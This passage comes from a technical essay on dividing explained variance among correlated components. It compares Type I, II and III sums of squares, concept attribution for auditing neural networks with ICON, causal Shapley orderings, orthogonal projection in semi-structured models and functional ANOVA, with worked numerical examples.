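Type II compares a1 with a2 inside each column and takes a weighted average of the two differences. A column with n₁ observations in one row and n₂ in the other gets weight n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), so columns with many observations in both rows count most. Here b1 gets 68% of the weight and b2 gets 32%, which makes the average difference 3.17 and the sum of squares 45.3.

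Type III gives both columns equal weight whatever their counts, so the row means are 5 and 10. The sum of squares is their squared difference divided by ¼(1/8 + 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/5), which is 97.6.

| Procedure | A | B | Interaction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, A first | 320.0 | 1,062.4 | 97.6 | 1,480.0 |
| Type I, B first | 45.3 | 1,337.1 | 97.6 | 1,480.0 |
| Type II | 45.3 | 1,062.4 | 97.6 | 1,205.3 |
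| Type III | 97.6 | 878.0 | 97.6 | 1,073.2 |

The Type II and Type III sums fall short of the total variation between the cells, 1,480, because they omit shared credit. Hector and colleagues describe such a table as a composite, made from the last lines of several sequential analyses. In their plant data, the Type II entries, including the residual, add up to 6,195.4, which is more than the total sum of squares, 5,640.5.

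All four procedures give the same result for the interaction. If there is no interaction, A makes the same difference in every column, so the choice of weights doesn't matter and Types II and III test the same hypothesis. For the earlier table, in which only B mattered, both types assign 0 to A and 320 to B, and leave 180 unassigned.

### Marginality and the case against Type III

The statistician John Nelder set out the main objection to Type III in 1977. The marginality principle is that a model with an interaction should also include the main effects of the factors involved, which are said to be marginal to the interaction. Type III violates this principle because it calculates A's credit by comparing the full model with one that keeps the interaction but removes A's main effect. In a two-by-two table, the smaller model requires A's effects at the two levels of B to cancel exactly, such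 as +5 at b1 and −5 at b2. Nelder and others thought such models are seldom of scientific interest. Peter McCullagh, whom Hector and colleagues quote, went further, calling a zero treatment effect alongside a nonzero interaction a logical contradiction.

Venables derives marginality from a more general requirement that conclusions not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the example, a quadratic curve predicts the hardness of timber from its density. With density measured from zero, the linear coefficient is 9.43 with a standard error of 14.94, so the linear term looks dispensable. With density measured from its median, the coefficient is 51.99 with a standard error of 2.63, although the fitted curve is the same. A term's credit when fitted last is proportional to the square of the ratio of its coefficient to its standard error, so moving the origin multiplied the linear term's credit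 by almost a thousand.

The same thing can happen with concept labels, which are usually coded 0 and 1. Suppose an analyst fits A, B and their product to the table with the interaction, then deletes A to find its unique credit. That credit is 0 if b1 is coded 0, 142.9 if b2 is coded 0, and 97.6, the Type III value, if the codes are −1 and +1. Venables takes this dependence on an arbitrary choice of codes as a warning that the test itself makes no sense.

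Another objection is to the word "type". In the mailing-list post *Type III sums of squares*, Venables (2001) points out that every sum of squares is the squared length of a projection and measures what a larger model adds to a smaller one nested inside it. On this view there is only one type of sum of squares, and the analyst has to choose which two models to compare. Venables accepts that unusual cases can justify testing a main effect despite an interaction, but worries that an automatic option lets people draw conclusions about main effects without looking at the interaction at all.

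An analysis of foster-fed rats shows that the choice of models can matter a lot even when the order hardly does. The outcome is the weight gain of litters raised by foster mothers, and the factors are the litter's genotype and the mother's genotype, each with four levels. The cell counts are only mildly unequal. The sum of squares for litter genotype is 60.2 when it enters first and 63.6 when it enters after the mother's genotype, but its Type III sum of squares, which does not depend on order, is 27.7.

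### The case for equal weights

Defenders of Type III also object to arbitrariness, but in the group sizes. Smith and Cribbie give an example with simulated scores for gambling behaviour among former athletes. The women average 3.93 and the men 4.97, so the equally weighted mean is 4.45. The raw mean is 4.62 because the sample contains more men. If that surplus is an accident of recruitment, a hypothesis about former athletes should not depend on it. Weighting the groups equally gives the same comparison as a balanced experiment would.

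This is the best argument for Type III, and it holds even if interactions are present. Howell and McConaughy argued in 1982 that researchers can rarely be sure interactions are absent, because a test can fail to detect one that exists. If that happens, Type III still compares well-defined averages. Shayle Searle, a prominent defender of Type III, called its careful use the best available option when all cells contain data and the model includes interactions, but he granted that the main-effect hypotheses may contain hidden interactions. TIBCO's *Sums of Squares*, a help page for the program Statistica, goes further and estimates that researchers are interested in Type III in "99% of all ANOVA applications".

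Gary McClelland offered a milder defence of Type III on the R users' mailing list in 2008. He wrote that when the model contains an interaction, the coefficient of A describes the effect of A where B equals zero. The coefficient changes with the coding because the coding determines which level of B counts as zero, and an analyst who knows this can choose the coding to study A's effect at one level of B at a time. He considered the tests equally valid and suited to different research questions. Venables (2008) replied in *a kinder view of Type III SS*, which was calmer than the earlier posts, and again asked analysts to specify both the hypothesis they are testing and the larger model they are assuming. The two men disagreed about the worth of Type III, but both wanted analysts to state their question before choosing a sum of squares.

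### What the Type III algorithm computes

For four decades, statisticians argued about Type III sums of squares although nobody had fully analysed the procedure. SAS had described it through instructions and examples. *Deconstructing Type III* (LaMotte, 2017) gave an explicit formula for it and proved several properties that users had long assumed.

If a model has one indicator variable for each cell, the interaction can reproduce every main effect. A main effect fitted last would then get zero credit, like a linear term fitted after a flexible network. Type III avoids this by first replacing the interaction's variables with a smaller set that cannot reproduce the main effects, and then measuring what A adds. Many such sets exist, and they give different sums of squares. One of them, the part of the interaction that is orthogonal to all the main effects, gives the Type II result. The dispute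 between Types II and III is therefore partly about which version of the interaction to remove first.

LaMotte proved that Type III tests exactly whether the equally weighted means are equal, provided the data can estimate all of them. They always can if every cell contains data, so the standard defence of Type III holds in that case. With empty cells, the result can be harder to interpret. In a three-by-three table where only cell a1b1 is empty, Type III compares a2 with a3 over all three columns but compares a1 with the other two rows over only b2 and b3. If all three diagonal cells are empty, the data cannot estimate any difference between equally weighted row means, yet the software still prints a Type III line for A with the full two degrees of freedom. Milliken and Johnson judged Type III hypotheses the worst to consider when cells are empty.

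An auditing dataset with many concepts is likely to have empty cells. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, and many may never occur in real images or patients. Leaving out higher-order interactions helps, provided the remaining model can estimate the means in question. LaMotte, who used Type III routinely but remained sceptical of it, considers it most useful for exploration, as a systematic way to screen differences between cells.

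### Type II and the comparison of sequences

Supporters of Type II accept Nelder's principle but still want one table that doesn't depend on the order of the factors. In *ANOVA for unbalanced data*, Langsrud (2003) answers the objection that Type II assumes there are no interactions. Type III relies on models that contain interactions without the corresponding main effects, and Langsrud thinks the argument against Type II depends just as much on unrealistic models. Donald Macnaughton recommended Type II as a default in 1998 and suggested the more descriptive names "higher-level terms omitted" for Type II and "higher-level terms included" for Type III.

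The practical argument is about power, the probability of detecting a real effect. When there is no interaction, Types II and III estimate the same difference, but Type III gives a cell with two observations as much weight as one with eight. With counts of 8, 2, 5 and 5, its estimate of A's effect has about 15% more variance than the Type II estimate. Smith and Cribbie cite an example from Gallo (2000), a hypothetical drug trial in which one of four medical centres is a third as large as the others. Discarding the small centre's data increased Type III's power.

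Smith and Cribbie recommend that researchers use Type II routinely. They consider what may be true when a study finds no evidence of an interaction. If none exists, Type II is the more powerful test. If a small one exists, Type II is probably still better, although simulations show that this depends on the pattern of counts. If a large one exists but went undetected by chance, Type III may have more power, but the main effects are then of doubtful value. When there is clear evidence of an interaction, they would study it directly and ignore the main effects.

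Hector and colleagues recommend fitting the factors in several sequences, comparing the results, and reporting the model or models that suit the purpose of the study, rather than searching for one correct table. In the plant example, they want to know how removing neighbours affects plants of the same initial size, so they fit size first and treatment second. They also advise finding out why the counts are unequal, because an imbalance caused by a greenhouse accident should be interpreted differently from one that reflects a real biological association. Nelder and Lane had also favoured comparing nested sequential models. Smith and Cribbie see little use for Type I, because it tests a different kind of hypothesis for the first term than for the second, which researchers seldom want.

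### From cell means to network attributions

Each type therefore corresponds to a different question, and a reader needs to know which one to interpret a percentage. In the table with the interaction, A accounts for 21.6% of the variation between cells if B is ignored, 3.1% after adjustment for B's main effect, and 6.6% in the equally weighted comparison. A reader who learns only that "A explains 22%" cannot tell whether the figure includes variation that B could also explain. Similarly, to interpret a concept's share of a network layer, including the Type I shares that ICON reports, a reader needs to know which components came earlier, whether the model contained interactions, and how it weighted the different kinds of input.

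Marginality puts a main effect before any interaction that contains it, which supports the usual sequence in staged additive models. But it does not order two correlated concepts at the same level, such as age and income. If the model has no interaction terms, Types II and III both give each concept the credit it would get if fitted last.

The analogy with networks is weaker because statisticians designed the types for significance tests, while most network attributions describe how much variation a component explains. Much of the case for Type II concerns statistical power, which matters less when an analyst can run thousands of labelled inputs through the network. The main advantage of Type III also shrinks, because its hypothesis does not depend on the cell counts but its sum of squares does. If the four cells with means 0, 10, 0 and 20 contained five observations each, A's sum of squares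 would be 125 instead of 97.6, and its share would rise from 6.6% to 9.1%. Choosing Type III therefore does not give an analyst a percentage that is independent of the auditing dataset's composition.

A layer also has thousands of outputs, whereas a classical ANOVA has one. The closest statistical counterpart is ANOVA simultaneous component analysis, which fits the factors to many measurements at once and then finds the main directions in each fitted effect. Camacho, Ezenarro and colleagues (2026), in *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data*, apply it to 112 substances in the blood of patients with breast cancer. Differences between individual patients account for 43.5% of the variation and response to chemotherapy for 7.6%. With the other terms and the residual, the percentages total 101.1%, because unequal group sizes make the terms overlap. The excess was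 small enough that the researchers applied none of the three corrections. They used the squared size of each effect in a joint fit, which differs from the improvement in fit when the effect is added. For the table with the interaction and codes of −1 and +1, this calculation would give A a fourth value, 125.

With many outputs, the scale of each one also matters. Camacho and colleagues rescaled every substance to the same variance so that none would dominate. Without rescaling, a few neurons with large variance can determine a layer's percentages, as the dominant directions in language models do. The total can also hide effects confined to a few outputs. The same review describes a variant of the method that selects the affected measurements before testing.

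Summing over outputs can even hide the effect of order. In one example, two neurons have equal variance and two concepts have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Both concepts correlate with neuron 1 at 0.495, but only concept 2 correlates with neuron 2, at 0.7.

| Credit of concept 1 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Both neurons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted first | 24.5% | 0% | 12.25% |
| Fitted last | 8.2% | 16.3% | 12.25% |

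Reversing the fitting order lowers concept 1's credit in one neuron and raises it by the same amount in the other, so an analyst who looks only at the layer total would see no change.

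## The case for a chosen and declared order

One response to this dispute is to accept that credit depends on order, choose the order for a good reason, and publish it with the percentages. Psychologists have long done this in hierarchical regression. As the University of Queensland's *Psychological Research Methods Workbook* describes it, the researcher enters predictors in an order fixed beforehand and records the increase in R² at each step. Each increase measures the variance explained by the predictors added at that step beyond what the earlier ones explain, and a reader who would have chosen another order can at least see what the disagreement is about.

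### Reasons for putting a component first

The most common reason for choosing an order is that some variables cause or precede others. Age affects income but not the reverse, so giving age their shared credit counts its effect through income. Lewis-Beck argued that a causal model with direct and indirect effects evaluates a variable's importance better than ordinary correlation and regression.

Analysts may also fit simple terms before complex ones. Marginality requires this for main effects and interactions, and *Residualized relative importance analysis* warns that standard relative importance measures are unsuitable for interactions and for quadratic or cubic terms. Staged interpretability methods order whole parts of an explanation in the same way. If the readable part is fitted first, its credit shows how much of a layer people could describe with it, including anything the later parts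 could also explain.

A more cautious approach is to fit known nuisance variables first. An analyst who suspects that a network responds to the scanner can fit the scanner settings before the disease, and then attribute to the disease only what the settings cannot explain.

These reasons can conflict. Medical researchers often judge genetic data by how much it adds to the usual clinical variables. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, object that genes may act through those variables, for instance by affecting the stage of a tumour. They predicted relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer. Their model's C-index, the proportion of patient pairs it ranks correctly, was 0.754, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Leaving out the genes and refitting the model lowered the index by 0.023, which is 9% of the improvement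 over guessing. The genes' contribution averaged 0.173, or 68%, over the orders in which they precede tumour stage. Part of the gap may come from the method, since only the smaller figure involves refitting. But a clinician deciding whether to add a genetic test needs the smaller figure, even though a biologist studying how much genes matter may prefer the larger one.

Without a reason of this kind, an analyst can use the data to choose the order. Stepwise regression chooses by statistical significance, and MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, notes that adding variables one at a time and removing them one at a time can produce different models. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, explain single predictions with the iBreakDown method of 2019, which orders by effect size. It measures how far the average prediction moves when one variable is set to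 its actual value, and how much further a pair of variables moves it than the two do separately. It then sorts variables and pairs by the absolute size of these effects and credits them in that order.

In one of their examples, a model gives a two-year-old boy in second class on the *Titanic* a 96.4% chance of survival. If sex is entered first and travel class second, class counts for −6.6 percentage points and age for +81.2. If age is entered second instead, age counts for +26.6 and class for +48.0. iBreakDown avoids this choice by crediting age and class together with 53.5 points, but order still affects the contribution of sex, which is −19 points when sex enters first and about +2 when it enters after the pair.

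### How ICON ranks concepts

ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, applies the same strongest-first rule to the concepts in a network layer. It starts with two tables, H and C, each with one row per labelled input. H holds the layer's activations, and C holds the concept labels and the outcome the network predicts. ICON standardizes every column to mean 0 and variance 1.

The first step is partial least squares, a method for relating two large tables whose columns overlap. It finds a weight for each neuron (the vector u) and a weight for each label (the vector v), both vectors of length 1, that maximize

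covariance of Hu and Cv

The weighted sum of labels, Cv, is a latent concept, and Hu is the matching latent activation. ICON subtracts from each table the part that its own latent variable explains, then repeats the search on the residuals. It stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables. The latent activations are orthogonal, so no part of the layer's variance is counted twice.

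Next, ICON regresses each latent activation hᵢ on all the labels and calculates

share of latent concept i = ‖γᵢ‖² × Var(hᵢ) × Rᵢ² / Var(H)

where γᵢ contains the coefficients that reproduce the neurons from hᵢ, and Rᵢ² is the proportion of hᵢ that the labels explain. Everything else goes into an unexplained share.

The labels within a latent concept can still be correlated, so the order in which they are fitted matters. ICON ranks them by squared weight in v, largest first, regresses hᵢ on them in that order, and divides the latent concept's share in proportion to the increments. A concept's final score is the sum of its portions over all latent concepts. The scores and the unexplained share add up to 1.

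ICON therefore uses a declared rule, but the order it produces depends on the data. The ranking can differ between latent concepts and layers, so age may come first in one latent concept and tenth in another. A reader would need all of these rankings to reproduce a score by hand.

When the model has a single output, such as the logit of a yes-or-no classifier, there is only one latent activation, and each label's weight is proportional to its correlation with the logit. ICON then amounts to a Type I analysis in which the labels enter in order of absolute correlation.

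Rane and colleagues call the ranking an "explicit allocation convention" that suits their purpose, which is to screen networks for shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature, such as a ruler in the photograph, that predicts the outcome in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Screening should avoid false positives, which are concepts that receive credit although the network does not use them. An example with two variables shows how the ranking helps. Suppose the logit depends on x₁ alone, with correlation r₁, and x₂ has correlation ρ with x₁. The correlation of x₂ with the logit is then ρr₁, which is smaller in size than r₁, so x₁ enters first. The formula for two components then gives x₂ no credit. In the opposite order x₂ would receive ρ²r₁², which is 88% of the full credit if ρ is 0.94.

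Adding the outcome to the labels serves the same purpose. If a concept merely accompanies the disease, the fit can then assign some or all of their shared variance to the disease label instead of the concept.

### Skin-cancer classifiers with an inserted shortcut

Rane and colleagues tested the method on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images. They removed the 795 images that already showed a microscope lens, then inserted an artificial lens into a percentage of the melanoma images. They trained one classifier at each percentage from 0% to 90%, in steps of ten. In the most affected classifier, 7.0 percentage points of accuracy depended on the lens artifact.

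They then audited all ten classifiers on the same 2,459 test images, with the artifact in 10% of the melanomas, so that only the networks differed. At the logits, the artifact's share rose from about 0 to 43% of the variance explained by the 18 labels (nine artifacts and nine diagnoses). The labels left about 55% of the logit variance unexplained for the clean classifier and 42% for the one trained with the artifact in 40% of melanomas. In every hidden layer, they left about 80% or more unexplained.

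The test that had misled the linear probe raised the artifact's correlation with melanoma only in the auditing data. In that test, ICON gave the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers of the clean classifier. The researchers also stamped a time on some test images that contained the microscope. None of the classifiers had been trained on images with such a stamp, and ICON gave the stamp less than 1% even when its correlation with the microscope was 0.95.

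Comparing layers helps separate what a network encodes from what it uses. The microscope appears in the early layers of the clean classifier because it is visible in the image, but it fades starting four layers before the logits. In the classifier trained with the artifact in 40% of melanomas, the microscope keeps a large share up to the logits.

### Brain scans and binge drinking

The brain-imaging audits used magnetic resonance scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, with 30 concepts and the outcome as labels. In the first audit, a network was trained on a sample of about 6,000 to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported never doing so. Its accuracy was 60.0%, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the logit mainly to sex, and the outcome explained almost nothing more once sex had entered the decomposition. A linear probe also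 scored sex highly, but it gave credit to the outcome, body mass index and a history of addiction as well.

The order has little effect on this result, because sex and binge drinking have a correlation of only 0.23. If the logit depends only on sex, drinking would get about 5% of sex's credit even if it entered first. Rane and colleagues also retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, so two thirds of the margin over guessing disappeared. Because the retrained network is a different one, this supports the audit only indirectly, by showing that the scans contained little besides sex for a network to learn from.

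The second audit examined a network that estimates age from the scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. On 5,000 held-out people, ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's estimates to actual age and less than 1% to a handful of other concepts, leaving about 22% unexplained. Age enters first at this output, so the 77% includes everything that age shares with the other concepts. Employment status ranked highest after age in a linear probe, with a score of 0.360, but its ICON score was 0.000.

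Rane and colleagues ran two further tests on the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight concepts in all. One test removed a concept's correlation with age from the test set, which should increase the error if the network uses the concept as a proxy for age. They could do this for six of the eight concepts, and the average error changed by at most 0.069 years, which was not significant. The other test checked whether the estimate still depends on a concept after adjusting for age and the other seven concepts. The estimate still depended on scan date, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, the same three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age.

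This agreement is encouraging, but the second test also puts age first, so it cannot show whether age deserves the shared credit. The first test can address that question, but the researchers could not apply it to employment status, the probe's top-ranked concept, because some age groups lacked a category (the youngest included no retired people, for example). The evidence for employment status therefore comes only from the second test.

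### Near-ties and weaker causes

Strongest-first ranking works well when one of two correlated concepts has no influence. When both have some, a tiny difference in strength can decide who receives most of the credit. Suppose a network's logit is

logit = 0.5 × disease + 0.4 × scanner setting + noise

where the logit and both labels have variance 1, and the labels have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The disease label then correlates with the logit at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86, and the scanner setting at 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85.

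| Label | Squared weight | Credit if disease ranks first | Credit if scanner ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 50.6% | 73.96% | 4.75% |
| Scanner setting | 49.4% | 3.04% | 72.25% |
| Total | 100% | 77% | 77% |

ICON puts the disease first, so the scanner setting receives 3% of the variance although its direct effect is four fifths as strong as the disease's. It would not appear by name in ICON's charts, which label only concepts that reach 5% in some layer. If the ranking flips, the network appears to rely on little except the scanner setting. A hospital would therefore make opposite decisions about the same network depending on which ranking the audit used.

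Such ties become more likely as the correlation ρ between concepts rises. If the direct effects are a and b, with a the larger and both positive, the concepts' correlations with the logit differ by (a − b)(1 − ρ), and the weaker concept keeps only b²(1 − ρ²). Both quantities shrink to zero as ρ approaches 1, so the allocation of credit depends on a smaller difference when the concepts share more of it.

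Sampling noise can easily exceed a gap of 0.01. For normally distributed variables, about 23% of audits with 250 labelled inputs would put the scanner first, and about 15% with 500. In simulations by Rane and colleagues, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled inputs. With 5,000 inputs, the ranking would almost never flip by chance, but imperfect labels could still reverse it. If the recorded diagnosis correlates at 0.98 with the true one, its correlation with the logit drops to 0.843, and the scanner ranks first however large the dataset is.

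An analyst can detect a near-tie by resampling the inputs and recalculating the ranking each time. If there is a near-tie, each label's credit jumps between two distant values across resamples, so a plot of all the results is more informative than a mean with an error bar.

Rane and colleagues point out that ICON records the shared variance. The squared weights show which concepts make up a latent concept, so groups of overlapping concepts remain visible. In the example, the weights are 50.6% and 49.4%, which should make readers wary of a split of 74 to 3. The weights are a useful safeguard if they appear next to the scores, but readers also need the correlations between the labels, because two uncorrelated concepts with equal effects would also have weights of 50% each and no shared credit.

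With three or more labels, the rule can also produce the false positives it is meant to prevent. Suppose two uncorrelated concepts, patient age and scanner type, each affect the logit with a strength of 0.6. A third concept, a hospital with older patients and an unusual scanner, has no effect but has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them. The two causes correlate with the logit at 0.6, and the hospital correlates with it at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.84. The hospital therefore enters first and receives 70.6% of the variance, which leaves 1.4% for the two causes together. ICON's simulations did not test this case, because each spurious concept was a proxy for only one cause.

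### Respecting a partial causal order

An analyst who knows something about causes need not leave the ranking to the data, or commit to one complete order. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, start from order-averaged credit, the mean of a component's sequential credit over all possible orders, and give each order π its own weight w(π):

credit of i = Σ w(π) × [value of the earlier terms plus i − value of the earlier terms]

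Orders that contradict a known causal relation get weight zero, and the remaining orders equally share a total weight of 1. The credits still add up to the total, and a variable that never changes the value still gets no credit. The method gives up symmetry, the requirement that two interchangeable variables receive equal credit. If one of them is known to cause the other, Frye and colleagues see no reason to treat them equally.

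They applied this to a network that predicts from 12 census variables whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to precede the other eight, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small value when all orders counted, but the largest value of any variable under this restriction, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

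The same knowledge can also justify the reverse order. In a simulated admissions dataset, a university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. Frye and colleagues entered department before gender, and gender's credit vanished. When they added an unrecorded advantage for men, gender kept some credit even though it was entered after department. Entering gender first would have measured its whole influence, including the part that runs through the choice of department. The causal graph is the same whichever order is used, so the analyst can use it to choose an order only after deciding which influence to measure.

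The *shapr* package (2025) lets users specify a partial order by sorting variables into groups and choosing which groups come first, without ranking the variables inside a group. Restricting the orders can also save computation. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies data in which one variable influences all the others and no other links exist. For such data, averaging over all orders is intractable even for trivial models, but averaging over the causal orders takes polynomial time for models such as decision trees.

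The results are only as good as the causal knowledge behind them. Frye and colleagues ask users to have a domain expert verify that knowledge, and van de Wiel and colleagues warn against reading the credits as causal effects. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) identify another difficulty, which arises when the target causes the variables. If X affects M and M affects the target, X enters first and receives credit. But if the target affects M and M affects X, M enters first and X receives no credit, although X may be just as closely associated with the target. Medical images often fit the second pattern, because the disease produces the signs that doctors label.

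A further problem for network audits is that the causal order of the data may not match what the network uses. In the skin-cancer experiment, the diagnosis came first because the researchers inserted the microscope according to the melanoma label. Suppose a classifier's melanoma logit depends only on the microscope, and microscope and melanoma have a correlation of 0.94 in the audit images. The causal order would give 88% of the credit to melanoma and 12% to the microscope, so a classifier that ignores the lesion would look almost sound. ICON's ranking would put the microscope first and give it all the credit.

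## The case for forcing the parts to be orthogonal

Declaring a fitting order makes a split transparent, but another analyst can always declare a different one. A stricter approach is to build the model so that its parts cannot overlap, which makes the fitting order irrelevant. Analysts usually do this with a projection that removes from one part everything the other could have explained. This makes the split unique, but someone must still decide which part gives up the overlap, and that decision divides the credit just as a fitting order would.

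### Taking the linear part out of the network

Semi-structured regression, which adds a readable linear term to a deep network, can put an effect such as 5x in either part. To prevent this, Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, added a step between the network's last hidden layer and its output. Let X be the matrix of variables in the linear term, with one row per example, and U the matrix of features in that hidden layer. The step replaces U with

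Ũ = (I − P)U, where P = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Multiplying a column of numbers by P projects it onto the span of X, the set of all weighted sums of the linear variables. Multiplying by I − P keeps only the part orthogonal to that span. The prediction is then Xw + Ũγ, where w and γ are the weights of the two parts. The network can no longer represent any share of 5x, so the whole effect has to appear in w.

When the model also includes smooth curves for single variables, Rügamer and colleagues first separate the linear effect from the curve, so that the curve shows only the deviation from a straight line. They then use projection to make the network's part orthogonal to both.

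Without a constraint, the coefficients can be badly wrong. In simulations by Rügamer, the typical error of an unconstrained model's linear coefficients was usually larger than 1.5, the average size of the true coefficients. But projecting during training causes problems because networks train on small batches. If a batch has fewer examples than there are linear variables, the linear term can reproduce any output on that batch, so the projection removes the network's entire output. On one benchmark, the network's contribution shrank almost to zero and the mean squared error was 113, compared with 14 for a version that trained without the projection and applied it afterwards.

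This later version calculates the part of the trained network's output that lies in the span of X, subtracts it from the network and adds it to the linear term, so the predictions stay the same. *Semi-structured multi-state delinquency model for mortgage default* (2026) also uses a projection to reserve linear and other simple effects for the readable part, leaving the remaining nonlinearities and interactions to the network.

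### Three checks on a credit-scoring model

Unique coefficients may still describe only a small part of what a model does. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, therefore call identifiability a necessary condition for interpretation, but not a sufficient one. Their model, findr, predicts whether a borrower will default. Its score is a logit, the sum of a linear part and a projected network, and three diagnostics measure how well the linear part represents the whole:

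- The explained variability ratio is the variance of the linear part divided by the variance of the full score.
- The decision disagreement rate is the share of borrowers whom the linear part alone would classify differently, with the cut-off at a default probability of 50%.
- The counterfactual sign error rate applies to one variable at a time. It moves the variable in the direction that its coefficient associates with higher risk, and counts how often the full score falls instead.

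Medina-Olivares and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and on eight public credit datasets. The model can also include a fairness penalty, which was switched off for these results:

| Data | Linear share of variance | Decision disagreement | Highest sign error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, linear | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simulation, nonlinear | 0.556 | 0.123 | 0.038 |
| Taiwan | 0.527 | 0.084 | 0.470 |
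| Give Me Some Credit | 0.399 | 0.034 | 0.215 |
| UK Credit | 0.749 | 0.000 | 0.429 |
| Thomas | 0.981 | 0.005 | 0.051 |

When the simulated truth was linear, the network part accounted for almost none of the variation, as it should. In the Taiwan and Give Me Some Credit data, it accounted for about half or more of the variation and improved prediction. The probability of ranking a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter rose from 0.722 for logistic regression to 0.774 in Taiwan, and from 0.669 to 0.850 in Give Me Some Credit.

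Low disagreement can be misleading. Only 4% of borrowers in UK Credit defaulted, so both versions of the score probably put nearly everyone below the 50% cut-off and would agree even if they ranked borrowers quite differently. The sign errors are more revealing. For the worst variable in the Taiwan data, a change that should have raised risk according to its coefficient lowered the full score for 47% of clients.

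A correctly identified coefficient can have the wrong sign for most cases. Suppose the score is x³ − 2x, with x standard normal. The projection splits it into a linear part, x, and a remainder, x³ − 3x. The linear coefficient is +1, but the score falls as x rises wherever x is between −0.82 and 0.82, which covers 59% of cases.

### Uniqueness is not neutrality

The linear share in findr is the credit of the linear part when fitted first. This follows from applying P to the full prediction. Because PŨ = 0,

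P(Xw + Ũγ) = Xw

So, on the data used for the projection, the linear part is exactly the fit from regressing the finished score on the linear variables, with nothing fitted before them. The same calculation works for a network that has no separate linear part. The 0.527 for Taiwan therefore includes everything that both the linear term and the network could have explained, and it would fall to zero if a sufficiently flexible network were fitted first.

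For the function y = x + x³, again with x standard normal, the share of variance attributed to the linear term depends heavily on which term is fitted first. The variance of x is 1, the variance of x³ is 15, and their covariance is 3, so the variance of y is 1 + 15 + 2 × 3 = 22. If the linear term is fitted first, its slope is 1 + 3 = 4, and it explains 4² = 16 of the 22, or 73%. If the cubic term is fitted first, its coefficient is 18/15 = 1.2, and it explains 1.2² × 15 = 21.6 of the 22. The linear term then adds only 0.4, or 1.8%.

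Each of these results corresponds to an orthogonal split:

y = 4x + (x³ − 3x)

y = 1.2x³ + (x − 0.2x³)

The first split removes the overlap from the cubic term, and the second removes it from the linear term. Both splits are unique, and in both the variances add up to 22, so orthogonality gives no reason to prefer 73% to 1.8%. Semi-structured regression always uses the first. If a freely trained model learned x in its linear term and x³ in its network, Rügamer's correction would move 3x out of the network and change the linear coefficient from 1 to 4, without changing any prediction. Steerling-8B's independence penalty also removes the overlap from the part people cannot read.

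The coefficient 1 is the slope of the curve at x = 0, and the coefficient 4 is the curve's average slope over the population. This average depends on the population. If the standard deviation of x were 2, the same function would have a linear coefficient of 13, and the linear share would be 64%.

The projection is still useful because two training runs that learn the same function get the same split on the same data, however they distributed the linear effects during training. The credit the linear part gets when fitted first is also the right quantity if the question is how much of a model a linear formula can describe. But a reader would be wrong to take 73% to mean that the nonlinear part could have explained only 27%.

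### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA extends this approach to every combination of inputs. It writes a function as a constant, plus a main effect for each variable, plus an interaction for each pair, and so on up to the interaction of all the variables. Wassily Hoeffding described the decomposition for independent inputs in 1948. The first terms are

f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − f₀

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[f | x₁, x₂] − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

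where f₀ is the overall mean and E[f | x₁] is the average output at a given value of x₁. When the inputs are independent, all the terms are orthogonal.

When inputs are dependent, these formulas no longer isolate the interaction. Giles Hooker's 2007 version instead requires each term to be orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of its variables, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) explains. An interaction between age and income then contains nothing that a function of age alone, or of income alone, could explain.

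The solution is unique if the inputs vary continuously within a bounded box and their joint density there has a finite upper bound and a positive lower bound. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves uniqueness under more general conditions, but it still has to exclude cases in which some inputs completely determine another. Concept labels can easily be related in this way. For example, if each hospital uses only one scanner, the hospital label determines the scanner label.

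Hooker's condition puts main effects before interactions, as the marginality principle does. Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that this condition results from a choice, and that separating the levels differently could give a different decomposition. *midr* (2025) makes the preference for simple terms explicit by defining its decomposition as the one whose low-order terms leave the least variation uninterpreted.

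Ferrere and colleagues trained neural networks on six tabular datasets. On three of them, main effects alone reproduced 88% to 94% of the variance of the network's output. On the other three, main effects and pairs together reproduced 91% to 99%. These figures show how well a simple description works, but because of the preference for simple terms, they include all the variance that those terms share with more complex ones.

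Hooker's condition also does not remove overlap between main effects. In the earlier example with the disease and the scanner setting, the main effects have variances of 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.4² = 0.16. The other 0.36 of the explained 0.77 comes from their covariance, which the condition does not assign to either label.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) also argues against requiring main effects to be uncorrelated. If the true main effects are x₁ and x₂ and these inputs are correlated, a decomposition with uncorrelated main effects cannot recover them both.

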